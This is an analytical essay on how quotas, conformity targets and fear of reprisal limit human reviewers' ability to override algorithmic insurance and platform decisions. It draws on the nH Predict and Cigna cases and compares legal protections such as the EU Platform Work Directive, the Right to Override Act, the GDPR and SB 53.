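A reviewer with the power to correct refusals, and to hold them back when the system fails, still has to open the files that contain the errors. Employers can make this harder in two ways. A quota fixes how many cases she must finish, which may leave her too little time to check them. A conformity target counts every correction against her, however much time she had to make it. An employer can fix a bad quota by hiring more reviewers or giving each of them fewer claims, but neither change would help a reviewer whose manager marks her down for departing from the recommendation.

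### What forty claims a day leave room for

Suppose the insurer's reviewer works 420 minutes a day and has to close 40 claims. A careful check takes 25 minutes, because she has to read the treatment notes and compare them with the policy and with earlier bills. Accepting the recommendation takes 3 minutes. If she checks *x* claims and accepts the rest, her day has to satisfy:

25*x* + 3(40 − *x*) ≤ 420

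So she can check at most 13 claims. Thirteen checks and 27 acceptances take 406 minutes, and a fourteenth check would run past the end of the day.

Now suppose that 4 of the 40 recommendations are wrong and nothing marks them. On average she will examine 4 × 13/40 = 1.3 of the wrong ones and accept the other 2.7 without reading the notes. She will examine none of the four on about one day in five, and all four on fewer than one day in a hundred. In a year of 220 working days, she will accept about 600 wrong recommendations this way, although she has never idled or broken a rule.

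The table repeats the calculation for other quotas, with the same assumptions that one recommendation in ten is wrong and that a careful check always finds the error.

| Claims a day | Most she can check | Wrong recommendations | Errors she examines, on average | Errors that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 13 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 6 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
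| 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 140 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

When the insurer raises the quota from 16 claims to 40, the reviewer finds only slightly fewer errors each day, so a manager who watches the number of corrections will notice little change. Nobody counts the errors that go through, which rise from none to nearly three a day.

The reviewer could catch more than 1.3 errors if she knew where to look. If the software marked the 13 recommendations with its lowest confidence scores, and these included three of the four errors, she could catch three. This works only for errors that get low confidence scores. A system that wrongly treats every second physiotherapy session as a duplicate may give each of those decisions a high score.

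The insurer could also narrow what it asks of her. Suppose 10 of the 40 recommendations are refusals. She can check all of them in 250 minutes, accept the 30 payments in 90, and use the remaining 80 minutes to check three of the payments properly. No patient would then lose money without someone having read the notes, but most wrong payments would get through. This may be reasonable if the insurer chooses it openly and doesn't blame her for the wrong payments.

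Corrections take time as well. If the insurer wants a written justification for each one, and that takes 15 minutes, she has time for only 12 checks on a day when she finds two errors. Polish job-centre counsellors, who had only minutes for each person, faced the same extra work.

Quotas of this kind also exist outside insurance. In a July 2026 paper, He and co-authors studied 802 software developers who worked under a mandate to double their output. An AI tool can produce the extra code, but somebody has to review it. A developer who spent two hours of a seven-hour day reviewing code would need four hours to review twice as much with the same care. Unless she gives up other work or learns to review faster, each change gets half the attention.

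### Whether extra time helps

The calculation assumes that a reviewer with enough time will use it to check. Experiments in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) give this some support. Giving people more time per decision reduced anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, in this case an AI model's prediction. In a second experiment, people got more time on cases where the model had low confidence, and were told why. They then did better on the cases where the model was unsure and wrong.

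In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance, and found that time pressure changed which kinds were useful. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the assistance differently from others, so the same deadline will not affect all reviewers in the same way.

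Both studies support the idea that time matters, but they give little indication of how much time a claims reviewer needs. The participants did short tasks and had no job at stake, whereas a reviewer works under the same quota for months and learns how little checking it allows. If she is given more time, she may not use it for checking. An employer who relaxes a quota should therefore recheck some accepted claims to find out whether reviewers catch more errors than before.

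### How a conformity target limits corrections

Suppose the insurer drops the quota, so the reviewer can check all her files, but expects reviewers to agree with the system on 95 per cent of claims. If she handles 1,000 claims and 100 of the recommendations are wrong, she will find 100 errors but can correct only 50 without missing the target. With a 99 per cent target, she can correct only 10. If an update doubles the error rate to 20 per cent, she can still correct only 10, which is now 5 per cent of the errors. A 99 per cent target doesn't prevent any corrections while the system is wrong in less than one case in a hundred. It starts to block them when the system gets worse and patients need them most.

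A conformity target also affects how the reviewer spends her time. She has little reason to spend 25 minutes looking for an error if correcting it would count against her, so she may accept most recommendations quickly and exceed any quota. Her manager would see a fast reviewer who agrees with an apparently accurate system.

A heavy quota makes a reviewer miss errors, but a conformity target may lead her to approve errors she has noticed. In the second case, legal protection from discipline would help her more than extra time.

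### The nH Predict forecasts

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns a target of this kind. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages care after hospital for older people on Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients to forecast how long the patient will stay in a nursing home. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the tool in a series for the health news outlet STAT, which the Pulitzer Prizes' website reproduces as *Finalist*.

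One patient they describe, Frances Walter, was 85 and had shattered her shoulder. The algorithm forecast that she could leave in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to the medical notes, she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. naviHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool to decide coverage, only to help patients' families and carers plan.

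In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 to 20 July 2022 and then stopped, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

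The plaintiffs allege that the companies set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the days nH Predict forecast, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated, even if the patient needed more care. They cite a second STAT investigation, from November 2023, for this. KFF Health News's *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarises the investigation's finding as pressure on medical staff to end payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents and dates it to 2023. A separate paragraph of the complaint, about instructions not to deviate, is based on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet prove.

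If the target existed, it left very little room to depart from the forecast. One per cent of Walter's 16.6 days is about four hours, and no whole number of days falls within 1 per cent of that forecast. Nobody could apply such a rule to each patient, so it would make more sense as an average across an employee's patients. Suppose she has 20 patients with an average forecast of 15 days, a total of 300 days. The target lets the actual total differ from that by three days. If one patient needs ten extra days, she exceeds the limit by seven, unless seven other patients each leave a day earlier than forecast.

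An employee who made no mistakes would usually miss such a target, even if the forecasts were right on average. If patients' actual needs vary around the forecasts with a standard deviation of six days, and every patient stays exactly as long as necessary, the average for 20 patients has a standard deviation of 6/√20, or about 1.3 days. The target allows 0.15 days either way, so she would meet it about 9 per cent of the time. If only long stays counted against her, she would still miss it almost half the time. To meet it regularly, she would have to let the forecast influence when patients leave.

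### What the company says its staff can decide

In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed on 4 February, UnitedHealth Group gives a different account of who decides. naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, health professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. According to the company, only the medical directors deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

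The company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool in nursing-home cases. The tool helps them plan a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home, and set dates for checking whether the patient still needs to be there. The company says the schedule ultimately depends on the coordinators' clinical judgement.

If this account is accurate, it answers much of the complaint, but a target for coordinators could still shorten stays. Without refusing anything, a coordinator who wanted to match the forecast could schedule a review for about the day it ran out and refer the case to a physician instead of approving more time. The physician would then decide whether the patient kept coverage. An independent physician with time to read the notes would approve a patient who plainly needed to stay, so the target would mostly affect borderline cases. The target would do much more harm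 if physicians were hurried or gave weight to the forecast.

Walter's case is some evidence that at least one medical director gave weight to the forecast. According to records that Ross and Herman obtained, one at naviHealth cited the forecast of 16.6 days when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. The case dates from 2019 and involved another insurer's customer. The director may have cited the number without relying on it, but it is hard to see why a physician who gave the forecast no weight would mention it in a coverage assessment.

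UnitedHealth Group also offered documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. That would rule out an obvious incentive for the directors, but not a length-of-stay target for coordinators. The company resisted handing over the coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators do not deny care and that their measures could not show what the directors relied on.

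### What the courts and the Senate have established

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected that argument on 9 March 2026. Her *Order* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required the company to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay. The records must go back to November 2017, before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, because changes in incentives and discipline after the tool arrived would be relevant. She refused the plaintiffs' broader request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

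The order does not show that the target existed. Parties to an American lawsuit can obtain documents that are merely relevant to a claim, and Elkins postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims and kept those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The remaining claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The coordinators are not suing, so even a victory for the patients would not settle what naviHealth owed its own staff.

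The most recent ruling, on 1 September 2026, was procedural. Elkins let the company amend its answer and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming expert witnesses to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The company wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which concerns the plaintiffs' claim that they overpaid for their insurance, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). The plaintiffs have not yet asked the court to certify the case as a class action.

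In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days after the hearing, UnitedHealth Group denied the paragraphs on the 1 per cent target and on discipline. Each denial is a single sentence, so a reader cannot tell whether the company denies having any target, disputes the 1 per cent figure, or objects only to the claim about dismissals. The forecasts and their role in scheduling reviews are undisputed, but the target, the discipline and any reliance on the tool to deny care remain allegations.

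The best official evidence of what happened to patients is *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 per cent of requests for advance approval of care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. In early 2021, the company tested a model that made reviews faster and increased denials. An internal committee attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

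That explanation could be right, because a tool that finds overlooked evidence should change decisions. It would be more convincing if someone independent had checked the extra denials. The Senate figures also cover requests for approval before care begins, whereas the alleged 1 per cent target concerns how long patients stay once admitted. The staff did not establish that predictive technology caused the increase. They found the figures troubling whether software or people had made the decisions, and recommended rules to stop algorithms from unduly influencing reviewers, who may face pressure to "rubber-stamp" recommendations.

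Successful appeals also don't show how often the company was wrong. The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, but that figure is the share of challenged denials that they believe were later reversed. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023, patients across all Medicare Advantage insurers appealed about 12 per cent of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. So at least about 9.6 per cent of all denials were overturned. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, the share of wrong denials would be nearly 98 per cent. The true share lies somewhere between the two. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the denials that nobody appealed were probably wrong less often.

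Ross and Herman report that naviHealth has published no scientific study of how well nH Predict performs in practice. A coordinator held to a target based on its forecasts cannot argue that they are unreliable if nobody outside the company knows how accurate they have been. LeadingAge reports in *Senators Query MA Plans on PAC Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) that two senators wrote to the same three insurers on 15 July 2026 to ask for more information. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal says in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* that they were responding to new reports by the health department's inspector general.

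### Signing denials in batches

Software can leave reviewers too little time for each case even if nobody sets a quota. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. It compares the diagnosis on a claim with the list of procedures Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. When the two do not match, it passes the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

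At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At the three minutes the hypothetical reviewer needs just to accept a recommendation, they would take 15,000 hours. Cigna's doctors had the formal authority to pay any of these claims, but a second per claim was not enough time to use it.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine procedures, and rejected the suggestion that doctors denied claims without examining them. It also said that PxDx checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures after treatment, and so does not deny anyone care. That last point is partly fair. An unexpected bill still costs the patient money, but it does less harm than having to leave a nursing home before being able to walk.

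There is also a case for automating such denials openly. If the rule is that a test is not covered for a given diagnosis, a doctor reading the file may have little to add, and a quick refusal that explains how to correct the code might serve patients better. A doctor's signature makes sense only if the doctor might sometimes decide differently. If Cigna's doctors did not read the files, their signatures misled patients about who had decided and left the doctors answerable for decisions they had not made.

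*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients suing Cigna in California asked the federal court on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of 3 million people, arguing that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case. Humana, which used naviHealth's tool as UnitedHealth Group did, faces a class action similar to the one against UnitedHealth.

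### The employer's case for targets

Employers have good reasons to measure output and consistency. If the invented insurer receives 1,200 claims a day and has 30 reviewers, each must close 40. If they checked every claim properly, they could close only 16 each, and the backlog would grow by 720 claims a day. The insurer would need 75 reviewers to keep up. Customers would pay for the additional 45 through their premiums, and most of the extra checks would confirm that the system was right.

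Consistency is also a matter of fairness. Two patients with the same injury and the same policy should get the same answer, but they may not if one reviewer is generous and another strict. An employer has to compare its reviewers to find this out. A forecast based on millions of patients gives the employer a common reference point, and a reviewer who departs from the forecast far more often than her colleagues may be making mistakes.

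UnitedHealth Group also argues in its filing that Congress wanted private plans to help control Medicare's costs, and that the federal agency in charge regards managing care after hospital as an important way to reduce inappropriate care. Ross and Herman add that nursing homes long made high profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed for care that was unnecessary or never delivered. Coordinators who never questioned a nursing home's view would do nothing about that problem, and some of their patients would be better off at home.

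These are reasons for having a forecast and for asking about patients who exceed it, but they don't justify penalising a coordinator who has a good explanation. An insurer that wants consistency can compare decisions on similar cases. If it compares each decision with the system's recommendation, it will rate reviewers who repeat the system's recurring errors as more consistent than reviewers who correct them.

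### Targets that leave room for real review

To test whether a target is compatible with review, suppose the system starts making twice as many mistakes and a careful reviewer notices and corrects them. If her score falls, the target is incompatible with review because it penalises her for doing her job.

| Target | The careful reviewer's score when the system gets worse | Compatible with real review? |
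|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations she accepts | Falls with every correction | No |
| Her patients' length of stay, compared with the forecast | Falls when she allows the extra days that patients need | No |
| Claims closed per day | Falls, because corrections take longer than acceptances | Only if the quota allows for checks and corrections |
| Days until the patient gets an answer | Falls if the team has too few people | Yes, if the team and not the individual answers for it |
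| Agreement with a second reviewer who has not seen the recommendation | Stays about the same | Yes |
| A minimum number of overrides | Rises | No, because it requires changes even when the system is right |

A quota in its usual form fails the test because it counts a claim that took 25 minutes the same as one that took three. The insurer could fix this by giving more credit for a checked claim than for one accepted without checking, roughly in proportion to the time each takes. It would then have to confirm that reviewers had done the credited checks, for instance by asking them to note the page of the file on which they based their decision.

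The insurer should decide how much checking it wants before it sets any quota. At the times assumed above, 30 reviewers can handle 1,200 claims a day if they check every refusal and a sample of payments, as long as no more than about 300 of the claims are refusals. To check every claim, the insurer needs either 75 reviewers or a lower volume of claims. Thirty reviewers with 40 claims each a day cannot meet a job description that tells them to correct every error.

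An employer can still use agreement figures to decide where to look. If one reviewer departs from the system three times as often as her colleagues, someone should recheck a sample of her claims without seeing the recommendations, and do the same for a colleague who almost never departs from it. Their evaluations would include the results of the recheck but not the agreement rates. A length-of-stay forecast can work the same way. When a patient stays past the forecast date, the coordinator explains why, and the extra days do not count against her if the explanation is sound.

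## Protection from reprisal

Even if an insurer hires more reviewers and drops its agreement target, wrong refusals may still go through because the reviewers who notice them expect trouble for correcting them. *Reprisal* is any adverse treatment for overriding the system. Dismissal is the most serious form, but an employer can also write a poor evaluation, pass the overseer over for promotion, or assign her unwanted weekend shifts. These milder forms are easy for an employer to impose and hard to trace to an override, so an overseer may fear them even at a company that has never dismissed anyone for disagreeing with its software.

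### How reprisal deters

Suppose an overseer considers only her own interests. Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong in the case before her. If she accepts a wrong output, it costs her A, perhaps in blame when the patient complains. If she overrides an output that was right, the mistake costs her B. Overriding also costs her r whether or not she is right, because she has to fill in a form, annoy her manager or risk a reprisal. She will override only if accepting would cost her more on average:

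*p*A > (1 − *p*)B + r

which is the same as

*p* > (B + r) / (A + B)

If A and B are both 1 and r is 0.4, she overrides only when *p* exceeds 0.7. If a wrong decision in either direction would hurt the patient equally, he is better off with an override whenever *p* exceeds 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.7, she therefore accepts recommendations that are more likely wrong than right. If she has 100 files, each with a 60 per cent chance that the recommendation is wrong, she will accept all 100 recommendations and leave about 60 errors, whereas overriding them all would leave about 40.

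B and r are easy to confuse. Melissa Beebe, the Californian nurse, expected to be disciplined for a mistaken override, which is a high B. Polish counsellors had to type a justification for every change, right or wrong, which is part of r.

| Working conditions | A | B | r | She overrides when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame for either mistake, no reprisal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal blame, and reprisal for any override | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
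| Nobody rechecks the outputs she accepts | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Nobody rechecks them, and reprisal for any override | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | Never |

In the last row the formula gives a threshold of 1.17, which no probability can reach. Whenever r is at least as large as A, she is no better off correcting an error than accepting it, even if she is certain of it. Removing the reprisal would lower her threshold only to 0.83, because she would still hear about her mistaken overrides and seldom about the errors she let through. An employer that wants her to override at 0.5 also has to check the recommendations she accepts.

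The best threshold for the patient also depends on the stakes. If obeying a wrong instruction to give fluid would do ten times as much harm as wrongly withholding it, the nurse should withhold it once the chance that the instruction is wrong passes 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Her own threshold stays at 0.7 unless the hospital takes the same stakes into account in how it treats her.

Reprisal is usually uncertain, so its contribution to r is its probability multiplied by the loss. If dismissal would be 20 times as bad for the reviewer as blame for an ordinary error, a 2 per cent chance of it makes r 0.4. If a law then gives her an even chance of recovering three-quarters of that loss in court, her expected loss if dismissed falls to 12.5 times the blame, r falls to 0.25, and her threshold falls only to 0.625. A law that made the dismissal void from the start would lower her threshold much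 further. Her decision depends on the probability she believes, so a protection she has never heard of or does not trust has no effect on it.

Most overseers also care about the people affected. If the reviewer gives the patient's loss as much weight as her own blame, that adds 1 to both A and B, and the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.6. This concern therefore narrows the gap but does not close it. The size of r in real workplaces cannot be determined from the model.

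### What the Platform Work Directive gives overseers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, contains an explicit protection of this kind. It covers digital labour platforms, which are companies that use software to organise paid work such as deliveries, taxi rides or cleaning. Article 10(2) requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about the people who work through them. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority they need, including authority to override the decisions. The article also protects these staff from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions.

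The EU Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee a platform's automated decisions from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions, and it says their authority must include overriding those decisions. An employee on a risk team like Uber's who refused to deactivate a driver would be exercising her functions, so the platform could not lawfully punish her for it. The wording does not make protection depend on the override proving correct. Article 26 of the AI Act offers overseers no such protection and does not name overriding as part of their authority.

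If oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, or a decision that infringed somebody's rights, Article 10(3) requires the platform to take the necessary steps, which may include modifying the system or no longer using it. The platform decides which steps to take based on the overseer's evidence, and the article does not give an individual overseer the power to halt the system.

The directive does less to help her enforce her protection. Articles 22 and 23 protect "persons performing platform work", meaning the drivers, couriers and cleaners. If a courier establishes facts suggesting that a platform dismissed him for exercising his rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason. Article 18, on redress and compensation, also refers only to people who perform platform work. An overseer who restores the courier's account has none of these procedural advantages unless her country's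 law provides them.

Article 21 would give her some help, because it requires states to let courts order a platform to disclose evidence in proceedings about the directive. Data-protection authorities enforce the data-protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A platform could argue that how it treats its own staff is an employment matter and falls outside that power. If that argument succeeded, each state would have to rely on the penalties in its national law.

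### Four states by the deadline

A directive binds governments, so a worker generally cannot invoke it against a private company until her country has written it into national law. Only four of the 27 member states did so by the deadline of 2 December 2026, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444, 2026), a Hungarian summary of the same report. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

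A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted three states, not including Lithuania, and noted that eight, including Germany, had not even published a draft. The European Commission can now open infringement proceedings, which can take years and may end with fines from the Court of Justice. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for transposing the directive that protects whistleblowers late. Human Rights Watch suggests that some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform rules. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them.

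Even where a state has acted, overseers' protection depends on how the national rules are worded. Italy's draft decree, which Certifico (2026) published in the version that reached the Chamber of Deputies on 31 July, required platforms to give overseers "authority and autonomy" to refuse or change automated decisions. Overseers could go to court over dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment that resulted from their work, and the labour inspectorate would fine the platform. The draft did not shift the burden of proof to the platform.

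It also contained a large exception for systems that counted as high-risk under the AI Act. For these, the platform would meet its duty to provide competent and autonomous overseers by adopting the human oversight measures in Article 14 of that Act. Article 14 is mostly about software design and does not yet bind anyone. The AI Act treats many systems that allocate work or evaluate workers as high-risk, so the exception could have applied to much of what platforms use.

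The final version, Legislative Decree 208/2026, took effect on the day of the deadline. LavoriPubblici's *D.Lgs. 208/2026* (2026) explains that platforms must use staff with the skills and autonomy to intervene, that only a human may close an account, and that automated closures are void, except for security suspensions of up to 72 hours. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) lists fines of €3,000 to €10,000 for breaches, rising to €60,000 when a breach affects at least 50 workers and sensitive matters such as pay or dismissal. Both summaries focus on couriers' rights and leave out what happens to an employee whose manager punishes her for reopening an account.

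### The Right to Override Act

In the United States, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more detailed protection for health care in the *Right to Override Act* (2025), S. 2997. The bill would cover "AI/CDSS", short for artificial intelligence clinical decision support systems. The definition includes technology that applies clinical guidelines as well as models trained on data, so an alert that follows a fixed rule could count. Under the bill, overriding an output means making a decision contrary to it.

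Employers would have to adopt a policy that lets professionals override an output in good time if they judge it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. They would also have to train staff to override outputs and set up a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, to review how the policy works. Section 201 would forbid any adverse employment action against a professional for overriding an output in accordance with the policy requirements.

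The bill's list of adverse actions is useful even outside health care because it includes less obvious reprisals. Besides dismissal, demotion and retaliatory investigations, it covers a more burdensome schedule, a poor performance review, denial of a pay rise, loss of training or remote work, and reassignment to unsuitable duties. Two general clauses cover any other action or inaction that leaves the professional materially worse off. A manager who enforced a conformity target by marking someone down for overrides would be taking one of the listed actions.

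The bill's definition of a health care professional includes people whom a health plan employs or pays to decide on coverage. Care coordinators like those in the naviHealth lawsuit, who say whether a stay still looks necessary, would have a good claim to protection. So might the hypothetical claims reviewer, even without a clinical licence, since the clause on health-plan staff does not repeat the requirement to hold one. But the bill protects professionals "acting in the scope of practice", and an unlicensed reviewer has no scope of practice in the usual sense. A court would have to decide what the phrase means for her.

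Someone who suffered a reprisal could complain to the Labor Department, which could fine the employer up to $76,987 for each violation and up to $769,870 for each repeat violation. She could also sue in federal court for lost pay and other actual damages, or up to three times as much, plus statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each violation of section 201. The court could reinstate her temporarily during the case, which may be worth more to her than a larger sum later because it reduces her loss when she cannot pay her rent. Employers could not use a clause she had signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration.

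A hospital could reasonably object that the section protects overrides based on the professional's own judgement without requiring that judgement to be reasonable. A manager would find it hard to discipline a doctor who sincerely distrusts all software and overrides sound advice every day.

The bill would also prohibit sharing "override data" about an identifiable professional, except with patients and in legal proceedings. This would keep the data from some of the people who might misuse it. But if a court treated a report within the hospital as sharing, the ban could also stop a quality team from passing on a finding that one ward's overrides are harming patients. Hospitals could still review how the software itself performs. The definition is also too broad, since a rule written for opaque models would govern an ordinary dosage warning.

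The bill would prevent much of the punishment that an employer can impose for a mistaken override, but Section 303 leaves patients' malpractice and negligence claims unaffected.

The bill's sponsors introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. If both chambers don't pass it before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and a sponsor must introduce it again. For now, American clinicians who override an AI system depend on state law, their union contracts and their employers' policies for protection.

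### Data protection officers

The EU has longer experience of protecting data protection officers, whose job also involves saying no to their employers. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint one to advise them on data protection law and monitor whether they follow it. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management.

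The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on data protection officers describe such penalties, which include a missing or delayed promotion and the denial of benefits that other employees receive. A threat counts even if the organisation never carries it out. This fits the inequality well, since even a manager's hint of a bad year raises a reviewer's r.

The Court of Justice interpreted Article 38(3) in *Leistritz* (2022). A German company had dismissed its data protection officer in a reorganisation, saying it was outsourcing her work. German law allows an employer to dismiss an officer only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with her tasks, and the company argued that this went further than EU law permits. The Court held that member states may provide this stronger protection as long as it does not undermine the GDPR's aims. For example, it must not prevent the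 dismissal of an officer who no longer has the professional qualities the job requires or does not do it properly.

The German rule addresses a weakness in every protection that depends on motive. Under Article 38(3) alone, a company that wants to get rid of an awkward officer can reorganise her department, and she has to show that the reorganisation was a pretext. The German rule requires a serious reason for any dismissal, so her employer's hidden motive matters much less. The drawback is that an employer with a genuine need to reorganise has to keep her too. Few legislators would extend such a rule to thousands of claims reviewers, but it could suit a small group of people with the power to halt a system.

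In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court considered a data protection officer who also chaired his company's works council, the body that represents employees. It held that a conflict of interest may exist if an officer's other duties would have him decide the purposes and means of processing personal data. Employers could apply the same idea to people who oversee AI systems. An overseer who is also responsible for how quickly claims are handled has a conflict of interest when she decides whether to halt the system that keeps them moving, and protection from her manager would not remove it.

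The officer is still a poor model for an overseer in one respect, because she advises and monitors but the GDPR gives her no power to reverse a decision. The organisation can listen to her, keep her in her post and carry on as before.

### Why protecting a report does not protect an override

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a similar limit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. These developers may not retaliate against certain employees for disclosing information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

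The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed of their response.

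SB 53 does not cover the insurer's reviewer, because her employer uses an AI system but does not develop frontier models, and a wrongly refused physiotherapy bill is not a catastrophe. If a law gave her the same protection for reporting any error to anyone, she could tell her manager that the system is treating second sessions as duplicates, and the insurer could not punish her for it. But the refusal letter would still go out that evening, because the decision would rest with the people who received her report.

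Suppose she reports the fault and also changes 50 refusals to payments. The insurer dismisses her, saying that her report was helpful but that she exceeded the agreed rate of changes. If the law protects only reports, the insurer has a defence, and that defence is stronger the more clearly its records show that it dismissed her for the overrides.

The same gap appears in the inequality. Protection for reporting makes it safer to raise a suspected error but does not reduce r, what the reviewer stands to lose by overriding. A self-interested reviewer who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a refusal is wrong will therefore report the pattern and accept the refusal. That is better than silence, since the insurer may repair the system for later patients, but it does not help the current patient unless somebody acts on the report before the payment run closes.

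If an employee at a frontier developer whose job includes stopping tests that are going wrong stops one and writes to her manager to explain why, SB 53 may protect the message. It is much less clear that the Act protects her for stopping the test. She could argue that the halt and the explanation were a single disclosure, but the Act describes protected conduct as disclosing information.

A law that protected only overrides would not protect a reviewer who told a regulator about a fault she had no power to correct. The Right to Override Act covers overrides and complaints separately, in sections 201 and 202, and sets higher statutory damages for retaliation against people who complain, at $10,000 to $100,000 for each violation. Section 202 also protects anyone who exercises a right under the Act. A lawyer might argue that overriding is such a right, in which case the higher damages would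 also apply to retaliation for an override.

### Covert reprisal, proof and contractors

The four laws differ most in the cases that an employer can disguise.

| | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) | Right to Override Act (a bill) | GDPR, Article 38(3) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected act | Oversight, including overrides | Overriding, and complaining | Advising and monitoring | Reporting |
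| Poor reviews and worse shifts | Yes, as "other adverse treatment" | Yes, on the list | Yes, as penalties | Probably, as retaliation |
| Who has to prove the reason | National law decides | The employer, once she shows that the override contributed | National law decides | The employer, once she shows that the report contributed |
| Contractors | Yes, on a natural reading | Yes | Yes | No |

Rules on evidence matter because reprisal can be hard to tell from chance. In an invented case, an insurer needs a quarter of its reviewers to work each weekend. One reviewer works six weekends in the 12 weeks after she begins correcting duplicate refusals, when a fair rota would give her three on average. If the insurer drew names at random each week, she would work six or more weekends about 5 per cent of the time. Among 30 reviewers, one or two would normally work that many, so her rota alone proves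 very little.

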